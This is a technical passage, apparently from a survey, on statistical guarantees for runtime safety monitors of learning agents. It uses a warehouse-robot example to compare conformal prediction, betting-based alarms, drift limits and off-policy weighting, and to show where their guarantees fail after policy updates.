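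A fourth question, whether the robot has been away for more than two minutes, would fix this example. ProbGuard similarly adds a countdown to the state for traffic rules with a deadline. The designer still has to know in advance which parts of the history matter, and those may change after a policy update.

An earlier monitor, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), used an even simpler summary of the episode. It applies to agents that assign each action a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward if they take it. SMARLA treats two states as the same kind if their Q-values are close for every action. It records which kinds have occurred so far, but not their order or how often each occurred. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from this record.

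The simple summary ignores order, so a robot that skidded and then slowed down has the same summary as one that slowed down and then skidded, although the second may be in more danger. In a simulated highway task, Zolfagharian and colleagues tried a summary that also counted how often each kind of event had occurred. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, reached 92% by step 20, compared with 85% by step 15 for the simple summary. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps, so the more accurate prediction left less time to react.

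The tests of SMARLA covered 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it predicted all 99 violations and raised 11 false alarms. In a task with a car in a valley, it predicted all 132 violations and raised two false alarms. In a highway driving task, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms there were false.

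SMARLA also reports a 95% interval for each prediction, calculated as the average over m trees plus or minus 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. If σ is 30 percentage points, the margin is 5.9 points with 100 trees and 0.6 points with 10,000 trees trained on the same data. The interval therefore reflects how many trees there are and how much they disagree, and it does not have a 95% chance of containing the true risk. The interval model and ProbGuard have guarantees that specify conditions under which their estimates are reliable, but SMARLA has no such guarantee, even for a fixed policy. If the agent keeps learning, its Q-values change, and SMARLA may classify a familiar situation as a kind that never occurred in the training data, which it then ignores.

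### Testing whether a run will succeed

An alarm can have a statistical guarantee even if the score it is based on has none. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) study language-model agents that solve mathematics problems or answer questions in several steps. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. The hypothesis being tested is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have produced a correct answer.

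A rule that stops a run when the verifier puts its chance of success below 1% does not limit false alarms to 1%, even if the scores are accurate on average. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99% of runs get a score of 0.5% and the other 1% get a score of 50%, and both scores are correct. Out of 100,000 runs, about 495 with the low score and 500 with the high score succeed. The rule stops every run with the low score, and therefore about half of the successful ones. This happens because successes are so rare overall that the low-scoring runs contain half of them, even though very few of those runs succeed.

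E-valuator uses the scores to calculate a wealth, as in the betting monitors. After each step, the wealth is the probability of the scores so far among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs. If these probabilities were known, Ville's inequality would limit the false alarms. But the method has to estimate them from past runs, and errors in the estimates can push false alarms above the limit. On several of the six datasets, a test that relied on Ville's inequality raised too many false alarms.

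E-valuator therefore sets its threshold with a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest wealth that each run reached and chooses a threshold near the top of these values, so that, with a chosen confidence, at most the permitted share of future successful runs will exceed it. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence requires 59 successful runs, and a 2% limit requires 149.

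The following results are for a question-answering dataset with the permitted false-alarm rate set at 40%.

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Calibrating the threshold keeps false alarms within the limit, and using the wealth instead of the latest score more than doubles the share of failing runs that the monitor catches. In a test on mathematics problems, E-valuator reduced the text the agent generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

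The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to come from the same distribution. Sadhuka and colleagues ensured this by splitting each dataset at random, so their experiments do not test what happens when the agent changes. They mention detecting unsafe runs only as a possible further use.

Using the method for the warehouse robot would be difficult. If each new policy needed its own calibration, setting the threshold would take the first 59 safe deliveries out of 100. The monitor would also have to learn what the scores look like before a violation, and 100 deliveries at a 2% risk provide only about two examples. Even if this worked, most alarms would be false. Over 1,000 deliveries at a 2% risk, a monitor that detects 78% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises about 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

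### Average coverage and the wet floor

E-valuator's calibration step is closely related to conformal prediction, a general method for turning any score into a prediction with a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction can also limit missed violations. Suppose the operator has records of 99 deliveries that ended in a violation, and notes the highest risk the monitor estimated in each one before the violation. The operator then sets the alarm threshold to the fourth-lowest of these 99 values.

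The next delivery that is heading for a violation adds a hundredth value. If the 100 deliveries are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The monitor misses the violation only if the new value is below the threshold, and so among the four lowest. The probability of this is 4%, however poor the monitor's estimates are, but very poor estimates will result in a low threshold and many false alarms.

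The 4% is an average over all violations, which statisticians call marginal coverage. An operator may expect the same rate under all conditions, or conditional coverage, but the method does not provide it. Suppose that 95% of deliveries take place on a dry floor and 5% on a wet one, and that violations are equally frequent on both. If the monitor misses 1% of the violations on dry floors and 60% of those on wet floors, its overall miss rate is

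0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%.

The 4% guarantee holds, but the monitor misses most violations on wet floors, and an operator who looked only at the overall rate would not notice this.

If the monitor can tell whether the floor is wet, the operator can set a separate threshold for each condition. This works for a few large groups, but not for every exact combination of moisture, load and speed. A theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage in every individual case unless its predictions are too broad to be useful. When conditions vary continuously, the same exact combination almost never recurs, so the records contain no example of it. A violation under that combination could look like anything, even a normal delivery. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 4% there, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at least 96% of the time whatever it observed.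 It would therefore also raise an alarm in nearly all safe deliveries. A designer can avoid this only by making a further assumption, for example that similar conditions lead to similar behaviour.

Separate thresholds also require more violations. A 4% guarantee needs at least 24 violations for each threshold. With 24, the threshold is their lowest value, and the next violation has a 1 in 25 chance of falling below it. To get 24 violations on wet floors, the robot would need about 480 in total, or 24,000 deliveries at a 2% risk. By then it would have used 240 policies, and violations by different policies are generally not exchangeable. Some conformal methods can handle changing data, but they give weaker guarantees.

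## What must stay the same for a guarantee to hold

The conformal miss rate from the last section applies only if old and new violations are exchangeable, and after a policy update they usually aren't. Other guarantees require different things to stay the same, and a few hold no matter how the risk changes.

### From identical episodes to no assumption

Episodes are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., if they all follow the same probabilities and the outcome of one gives no information about another. A robot's deliveries meet this condition if its policy is frozen, the warehouse never changes, and nothing carries over from one delivery to the next.

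Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed. Suppose a new robot is randomly and permanently assigned to one of two routes, where the risk of a violation on each delivery is 0.5% on one and 3.5% on the other. An early violation suggests that the robot is on the riskier route and makes later violations more likely, so the outcomes are not independent. But they are exchangeable, because every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely.

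Stationarity is an even weaker assumption. If the floor is wet for several days at a time, violations come in clusters. Shuffling the record would break up the clusters, so the deliveries aren't exchangeable, but they can still be stationary, with the same probabilities in every month.

Two further assumptions are that the record comes from a Markov environment whose transition probabilities never change, and that the policy acting in it is fixed.

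A learning agent's record can be nonstationary even in a fixed environment, because updates change how the agent behaves. In an earlier example, 10% of deliveries went down an aisle with a risk of 15.5% and the rest had a risk of 0.5%, for an overall risk of 2%. If an update raises the aisle's share to 30%, the overall risk becomes 0.3 × 15.5% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 5%, although nothing on the floor has changed. The term "nonstationary reinforcement learning" can obscure this. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) defines it by changes in the environment's dynamics, rewards or safety costs, which would exclude a robot that keeps learning on an unchanging floor.

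The bounded-change assumption allows the risk to drift by a limited amount per episode. Some guarantees need no assumption about how the risk changes.

| Guarantee | What has to hold | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Every episode has the same risk | Start again with no data |
| Average miss rate of a conformal threshold | Recorded and new violations are exchangeable | Calibrate again |
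| Interval for a Markov chain's long-run behaviour | Fixed environment and fixed policy | Start again with no data |
| Risk bound from a safety certificate | The environment fits the model, and the proof covers this policy | Prove again |
| False-alarm limit when testing a certificate episode by episode | Policy and certificate stay fixed within each episode | Holds for each later episode |
| False-alarm limit when testing an environment model | No condition on the policy | Still holds |
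| Interval for the current risk from a window of episodes | A known limit on drift | Holds if the update respects the limit |
| Confidence sequence for the running average risk | No condition on how the risk changes | Still holds, for the average |
| False-alarm limit when testing "every episode's risk is at most 2%" | No condition on how the risk changes | Still holds |
| Long-run miss rate of adaptive conformal inference | No condition on how the data change | Still holds, in the long run |

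The guarantees in the last three rows survive any update, but none of them bounds the risk of the next episode.

A formula may also lose its guarantee when the data stop being i.i.d., even if the quantity being estimated is still a simple average. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares several lower bounds on a deployed model's error rate, only one of which remains valid for the running average once the data may drift. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) states that any confidence sequence will work for the average miss rate of a conformal method, provided that it allows the expected value to change over time.

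### Two worlds with the same history

Without a limit on change, no monitor can give a useful bound on future risk. The proof compares two possible worlds.

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 deliveries and is about to receive its eleventh policy. The new policy has a risk of 0.5% in world A and 60% in world B. Everything before the update is the same in both worlds, including the floor, the first ten policies and all the probabilities. Each possible history of the 1,000 deliveries therefore has the same probability in A as in B.

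Let U be the monitor's upper bound on the risk of the next delivery, with 95% confidence. The monitor calculates U from the history, so U has the same distribution in both worlds. For the guarantee to hold in world B, U must be at least 60% with a probability of at least 95%:

P(U ≥ 60%) ≥ 95%.

The same inequality then holds in world A, so the monitor reports a bound of 60% or more in at least 95% of histories there, although the true risk is 0.5%.

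The argument also holds if the risk in world B is 99% or 100%, so a bound that is valid in every such world must be 100% in at least 95% of histories. The proof doesn't depend on the number of past deliveries, so a million would help no more than a thousand. An engineer can avoid this conclusion only by ruling out world B or by giving the monitor information that differs between the worlds, such as the results of testing the new policy in a simulator.

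A few clean deliveries give little evidence about the new policy's risk. A policy with a 25% risk completes ten clean deliveries with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If the monitor reported a bound below 25% whenever a new policy's first ten deliveries were clean, it would be wrong about that policy more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows, however good the previous ten policies were. Without an assumption that connects the policies, ten clean deliveries support an upper bound of 26%, compared with the 1.4% that the rule of three gave for the pooled record in the first warehouse example.

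### What a limit on drift buys

Suppose the risk is near 2% and changes by at most Δ from one episode to the next. The monitor estimates the current risk by the violation rate over the last k episodes. On average these episodes are about k/2 episodes old, so their average risk differs from the current risk by at most about kΔ/2. This is the bias. Chance adds a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/k) = 0.14/√k. A longer window increases the bias and reduces the standard error, and their sum,

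kΔ/2 + 0.14/√k,

is smallest at k = (0.14/Δ)^(2/3). If Δ is 0.001 percentage points, the best window is about 580 episodes.

| Largest drift per episode (points) | Best window (episodes) | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,700 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 125 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.88 |

An error of nearly 0.9 percentage points is large compared with a risk of 2%. A 95% upper bound needs about 1.6 standard errors instead of one, which makes the best window about 810 episodes and the margin 1.2 points. To show at a single check that the current risk is below 2%, the robot would need an observed rate of about 1%.

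*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule for a drift rate Δ. The best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3), so drift has to be a thousand times slower to make the error ten times smaller. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on this rate. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) finds the same rates for conformal thresholds.

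Gradually reducing the weight of old episodes works about as well as dropping them. If each episode's weight shrinks by 0.34% with every new delivery, the bias and standard error are the same as for the 580-episode window.

Δ is hard to justify. A drift of 0.001 percentage points per delivery adds up to 0.1 points between updates, but the earlier jump from 1% to 10% was 90 times as large as that total. An engineer can choose a larger Δ to be safe, but the changes it permits at each step add up. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) calls a limit per step very pessimistic for this reason, although it is the most common assumption in the field.

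Han and his or her co-authors also give a method that chooses the window without knowing Δ.

An adaptive-window method compares the violation rates in short and long windows, and if they differ by more than chance would explain, it treats the older data as out of date. Its error is as small as that of the best window, up to a logarithmic factor. However, this doesn't give the monitor a valid interval, because the method's estimate of the bias is at most twice the true bias but can be zero when the true bias is large, for example just after a jump. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that the true bias can't be determined from the data because every episode may have a different distribution, with only one observation from each.

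Some monitors don't account for the bias. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that uses risk bounds to decide how to respond to changing data. The paper derives the bound for a window by assuming the data are i.i.d. In the 580-episode example, such a bound would leave out up to 0.29 points of bias.

### Detecting a change

A monitor can instead keep all its data until it detects a change, and then start again. The drawback is the delay before detection. In an earlier example, a betting monitor that had lost wealth during 1,000 safe deliveries needed about 1,800 more deliveries to detect a rise in risk from 0.5% to 5%.

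An e-detector avoids most of this delay. One version opens a new account with a wealth of 1 before every delivery, bets with all the accounts, and raises an alarm when their total reaches a threshold A. While the risk stays within the limit, no account is expected to grow, so the expected total after t deliveries is at most t. The total is at least A at the alarm, so the first false alarm comes after at least A deliveries on average. With A = 1,000, an account opened when the risk rises to 5% reaches the threshold on its own after about ln 1,000/0.0163 ≈ 420 deliveries.

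In exchange, the operator gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. An e-detector that runs long enough will normally raise a false alarm, and with this threshold the guarantee allows one every ten policies on average.

A designer can keep the lifetime limit by dividing a single starting wealth among accounts that open at different times. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that uses a mixture of this kind. Suppose the warehouse monitor opens an account for each new policy and gives the k-th account a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares add up to 1. If the eleventh policy raises the risk to 5%, its account starts with 1/132 and reaches 20 after about 480 deliveries. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

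Neither method helps much with small changes. If the risk rises to 3%, an e-detector with A = 1,000 needs about 3,100 deliveries even with the best bet, and by then the robot will have changed its policy about 31 times. The update log already records policy changes, so change detection is most useful for changes that aren't logged, such as a worn wheel or a newly slippery floor.

### Giving old records less weight

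Conformal prediction can tolerate some change if it relies mainly on recent records. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past record i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and prove a limit on the coverage gap, which is how far the method can fall short of its stated coverage:

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after swapping record i with the new record. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and so is the gap. If the records are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of record i and the new record.

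In the last section, an operator used 99 recorded violations to set an alarm threshold with a 4% miss rate. Suppose now that the records are independent and that the distribution of the monitor's scores shifts by at most 0.2 percentage points, in total variation, from one violation to the next. With equal weights, the bound on the gap is

2 × 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) / 100 = 19.8%,

so the guaranteed miss rate rises from 4% to about 24%. If each record's weight is instead 0.97 raised to the power of its age, the gap is at most 10.9% and the guarantee improves to about 15%.

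Faster forgetting reduces the gap further but makes the threshold useless. With a decay factor of 0.9 instead of 0.97, the gap falls to 3.6%. But the method also reserves a share of the total weight for the new violation, equal to 1/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ), and that share rises to 10%. Because this is more than the 4% miss rate the operator wants, no threshold is low enough, and the monitor has to raise an alarm in every delivery.

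Barber and colleagues make no assumption about how the data change, but the operator must know the distances to calculate the bound and must choose the weights before looking at the data. Barber and colleagues recommend the method when people have some idea beforehand of how the data will change, such as gradual drift. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of the weighted method stayed near it. A policy update is a harder case. If it changes the scores completely, each dᵢ can be 1, and the bound on the gap equals the entire share of weight on the old records.

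### Correcting the threshold after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace assumptions about the data with feedback. Their method adjusts the miss rate that it uses to set the threshold. If α is the target and αₜ the rate in use at violation t, the next rate is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the monitor missed the violation and 0 if it caught it. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. With a 4% target, each miss lowers the rate in use by 0.48 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.02 points.

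The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the monitor raises an alarm in every delivery, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the monitor never raises an alarm, so it must miss and αₜ falls. The rate in use therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (tα − number of misses).

The left side is limited, so the difference between the number of misses and its target is limited too. After T violations, the observed miss rate is within

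(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

of α, whatever the data do.

For the warehouse, this bound is 193/T if the rate starts at 4%, where T is the number of violations. The miss rate is within 19 points of the target after 1,000 violations and within 1.9 points after 10,000. If each delivery has a 2% risk of a violation, reaching 10,000 violations takes 500,000 deliveries, over which the agent uses 5,000 policies.

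A larger step tightens the bound but makes the threshold unstable. With γ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 violations is 2 points. But a single miss lowers the rate in use from 4% to −0.8%, and the monitor then raises an alarm in every delivery until it has caught at least four more violations, which takes about 200 deliveries.

A good long-run rate is also weak evidence of the monitor's quality. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a method can achieve one without using any information about the data. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm in every delivery until it has caught 24 violations, then stay silent until it misses one, and repeat. Its long-run miss rate would be exactly 4%, even though it would miss every violation while silent.

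Gibbs and Candès's own method does better than this in practice. They tested it on forecasts of how much 12 stock prices would fluctuate. For all 12, its coverage over two-year periods differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. A fixed threshold failed clearly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that this result requires the amount of change to be known and the prediction model never to be refitted. That paper's method removes these conditions, but its accuracy over a short period still depends on how much the best threshold moves during that period.

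Enforcing the long-run rate too strictly can even do harm when nothing changes. If a perfectly calibrated monitor misses 4% of violations on average, the number it misses over T violations has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 × T), which is about 20 for 10,000 violations. To keep the count closer to its target than this, the monitor has to be made too strict at some times and too lax at others.

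Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that must keep their observed miss rate within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on any data. They prove that such a method can still be as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data if β is at most 1/2, but that its accumulated error on i.i.d. data must grow at least in proportion to T^β if β is larger. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, so its threshold never settles. To avoid losing accuracy unnecessarily, Gui and colleagues use ordinary conformal prediction and override it only when the miss rate is about to leave the permitted range.

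### Testing the risk under unknown shift

Timans and colleagues use bets to test whether the risk is at most ε at every step, with no restriction on how the data change. Their system is a frozen classifier with an adjustable threshold, such as the level of doubt at which it flags an image as unfamiliar. The monitor tracks the wealth from its bets separately for each candidate threshold and rejects a threshold when its wealth reaches 1/δ, so the chance of ever rejecting a safe threshold is at most δ.

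The limit δ on the chance of wrongly rejecting a safe threshold applies to each threshold separately, so with 100 safe candidates and δ = 10%, the monitor could wrongly reject ten on average. A threshold the monitor hasn't rejected may still be unsafe. For i.i.d. data, Timans and colleagues can reverse the bets to show that a threshold is safe, and that conclusion holds indefinitely. They offer no such assurance for changing data, which is consistent with the two-worlds argument, but they suggest it might be possible if the source or speed of the change is limited.

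Their worst-case bound on the detection delay is roughly proportional to

(ln(1/δ) + T) / (λμ),

where T is the time of the change, λ the stake and μ the amount by which the risk exceeds ε. The later the change, the longer the delay can be, as in the example of the 1,000 safe deliveries.

In the first experiment, a classifier trained on everyday photographs had to flag pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, and the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The second used 16 years of satellite images, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years. The third used about 12,000 measurements of a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was slowly wearing out. In all three, Timans and colleagues set both ε and δ to 10%. The betting monitor was the fastest of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. An alarm based on the running average of errors usually came sooner,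 but it rejected some thresholds too early.

These tests cover realistic changes in the data, but the model never learns during them, and Timans and colleagues leave updating the model to future work. Their experiments also use sliding windows. The guarantee remains valid if a window only helps to choose the stake. If the monitor recalculates its wealth from recent observations alone, each new window is another chance for a false alarm, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the overall probability of one.

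### Adapting a shield to changing traffic

A safety mechanism can also respond to change by becoming stricter. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a simulated car a safety budget for each episode. Each action uses up an amount that depends on how close it brings the car to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. At each step, a shield sets a limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, and lowers that limit if traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy's chosen action would exceed the limit, the shield substitutes a safer one.

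With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the first 50 steps use none of the budget, it rises to 10/50 = 0.2. As long as every action respects the limit, no step uses more than its share of the remaining budget, so the formula can only keep the limit level or raise it. The limit can then tighten only through the traffic adjustment, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening when costs accumulate.

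The study compares the same trained policy with and without the shield in four driving tasks. Each task has a stationary version and three versions with increasing changes in traffic. The average collision rate fell from 8.22% without the shield to 0.69% with it. The table lists the rates in the same order.

| Task | Stationary | Mild change | Average change | High change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10.00% / 0.05% | 12.31% / 0.84% | 19.92% / 1.91% | 2.54% / 1.98% |
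| Highway | 5.00% / 0.20% | 9.30% / 0.13% | 9.90% / 0.75% | 10.00% / 0.95% |
| Intersection | 8.00% / 0.15% | 4.18% / 0.19% | 4.38% / 1.97% | 1.44% / 0.61% |
| Racetrack | 7.00% / 0.20% | 4.00% / 0.22% | 4.83% / 0.39% | 18.67% / 0.45% |

The shield probably prevents many collisions, but these results are weak evidence that it works under change. In merging and at intersections, the unshielded car crashed least often under "high" change, so the labels do not rank the tasks by difficulty. In merging under high change, the shield reduced collisions by only about a fifth. Tomashevskiy used few random seeds, and some standard deviations are far larger than the rates, such as 14.5 percentage points for a rate of 1.44%.

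Some of the published numbers also look wrong. For merging without the shield, the three collision rates under change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances to other vehicles are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. Unrelated measurements are very unlikely to share digits like this.

A more basic problem is that the study does not compare its shield with one that has a fixed limit, so it cannot show that adapting the limit prevented any collisions. The policy also does not learn during the tests, so only the traffic changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does consider an agent that keeps learning. Its method forecasts how fast the environment will change and intervenes if the agent cannot adapt safely in time. In a driving simulation, it reduced violations mainly in short periods around changes in the environment.

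### Alarms that never stop

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor on a system that keeps learning, although it forecasts data instead of controlling a robot. Three frozen models predicted the next 96 values of five public data series, including weather, electricity use and traffic. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive, learned to correct these forecasts. The monitor used the filter's own errors.

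The monitor was a conformal test martingale, which bets against exchangeability. It ranked each new error score among the previous 250. If the scores are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so betting on unusually large scores brings no expected profit. The monitor was set to raise an alarm and start again when its wealth reached 20.

On artificial i.i.d. scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real series, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, and more than a thousand in some. A valid 5% limit would allow alarms in about seven of those runs. Han and Qu had not tampered with these data, but weather and traffic do change, so the alarms may have been correct that the scores were not exchangeable. They were still useless as warnings of harm because they came in every run.

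In a second test, on artificial data without drift, the monitor still raised alarms in all 60 runs when it read the filter's scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced these alarms to the learning itself. As the filter improved its estimate of the noise, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so new scores tended to rank above old ones. When the researchers held the estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs had an alarm.

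On the real data, holding it fixed did not help, partly because the forecasts overlap. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of the values they predict, so a single surprising value affects 96 scores in a row. To isolate this effect, the researchers simulated a forecaster that was already correct. The wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh values, compared with 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. On the real series, using only every 96th score reduced the share of cases with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%.

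A warehouse monitor could make the same mistake if, after every delivery, it tested the number of violations in the last 100 deliveries. Consecutive scores would share 99 of their 100 outcomes. An exchangeability test would also raise an alarm if learning reduced the robot's risk from 3% to 1%. A monitor that bets once per delivery against "the risk is at most 2%" has neither problem, because its guarantee does not require exchangeability. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises existing monitors for testing only a narrow range of conditions, such as exchangeability.

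Changing the alarm rule did not solve the problem. Han and Qu applied e-detectors to the same data. The e-detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. At a threshold of 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms, whereas exchangeable data would have produced between one and five.

The alarms also increased the filter's errors. Each alarm reduced the filter's confidence in what it had learned and made it adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the error exceeded the researchers' cut-off in all six runs. These failures occurred when the filter received the true values immediately, which is impossible in real forecasting. With a realistic delay, no run failed in this way, but the filter still had larger errors with the monitor than without it.

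Learning can also hide a real change. When the data shifted permanently, the filter adapted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. The frozen model's errors stayed high, which gave Han and colleagues a clearer signal that something had changed. A frozen forecaster can process the same data alongside the learning one without affecting anything, but an old policy for the warehouse robot would have to make its own deliveries to provide the same comparison.

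## When the policy changes or the monitor intervenes

Before a new policy makes any deliveries, a monitor can estimate the policy's risk from the old policy's deliveries by giving more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely than the old one to make.

### Old deliveries, new policy

In an earlier example, 10% of the robot's deliveries went down an aisle with a risk of 15.5% and the rest had a risk of 0.5%. An update then raised the aisle's share to 30%. The new policy uses the aisle three times as often, so the monitor counts each old delivery through the aisle three times. It counts every other delivery 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times. On average, the weighted violation rate is

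3 × 10% × 15.5% + 0.78 × 90% × 0.5% = 5.0%,

which is the new policy's true risk. Statisticians call this importance weighting. If an episode involves several decisions, its weight is the product of one ratio per decision:

w = [π_new(a₁ | x₁) / π_old(a₁ | x₁)] × … × [π_new(aₙ | xₙ) / π_old(aₙ | xₙ)],

where π(a | x) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state x. The warehouse's own probabilities, such as the chance of a skid, are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the monitor needs no model of them. It does need a log of the probability of each action, and the warehouse must not have changed in the meantime. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used such weights to calculate a lower confidence bound on the reward of a policy that nobody had yet run.

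The method also requires overlap, meaning the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one may take. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) excludes data from "upper confidence bound" learners for this reason. Such a learner always takes the action with the highest plausible reward, so every other action has probability zero.

Where overlap is missing, the weighted average is too low, as Thomas and colleagues note in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). A low estimate is cautious for rewards, which they were estimating, but dangerous for violations. If the old robot had never used the aisle, the weighted violation rate would be 0.7 × 0.5% = 0.35%, while the new policy's risk is 5%. It is safer to weight the clean deliveries and subtract the result from 100%. Here that gives 100% − 0.7 × 99.5% ≈ 30%, which in effect counts every delivery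 through the unknown aisle as a violation.

### The cost of long episodes

The weighted estimate is right on average, but a few deliveries with very large weights can dominate it. Suppose a delivery involves 20 choices between two actions. The old policy picks the two equally often, and the new one picks them 90% and 10% of the time. The ratio for each choice is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Its second moment, the average of its square under the old policy, is

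0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64,

and for the whole delivery it is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. As a rule of thumb, this is the number of old deliveries that provide as much information as one delivery by the new policy. The two policies simply behave too differently. In two thirds of its deliveries, the new policy picks its favoured action at least 18 times out of 20, which the old policy does about once in 5,000 deliveries.

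The second moment depends heavily on the size of the update and the length of the episode. The table gives its value when the old policy picks both actions equally often.

| New policy's choices | One step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.04 | 2.2 | 51 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.16 | 19 | 2.8 million |
| 90% and 10% | 1.64 | 20,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |

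Old data are therefore useful after a small update but nearly useless after a large one. Weighting the clean deliveries is safer than weighting the violations, but the resulting estimate is much noisier. Suppose the 60/40 policy runs for 20 steps, the risk is 2%, and violations are unrelated to the choices. To get a standard error of one percentage point, the monitor needs about 430 old deliveries if it weights the violations and about 12,000 if it weights the clean deliveries.

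The monitor can shorten the product by multiplying only the ratios up to the violation, since later choices cannot have caused it. This is called per-decision weighting. Another method replaces the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that under mild conditions the variance of the full product grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Under further conditions, the alternatives reduce this to growth with the square of the length. But they can also increase the variance. In one two-step example from the paper, it is 0.23 with the full product, 0.27 with per-decision weighting and 0.32 with the single ratio. The last figure uses the exact ratio, which a real monitor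 would have to estimate.

A monitor that recalculates a weighted estimate after every delivery also needs an interval that stays valid under constant checking. Stephan Bongers of CWI, a Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, described such intervals, called confidence sequences, for general reinforcement learning in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026. In a small grid game, the confidence sequence kept the chance of ever missing the new policy's true value within the permitted error, and an ordinary interval did not. The guarantee relies on the central limit theorem, so it is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only approximately, for large samples. Bongers accepts this because exact confidence sequences often need assumptions too restrictive for general reinforcement learning. The full paper was still in progress.

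Such an approximation is less reliable when violations are rare and the weights are uneven. With the 90/10 policy, there is an 82% chance that the robot picked the favoured action fewer than 18 times in every one of 1,000 old deliveries. The estimate would then leave out the new policy's usual behaviour, and the calculated error would probably be too small.

### Choosing the policy with the best record

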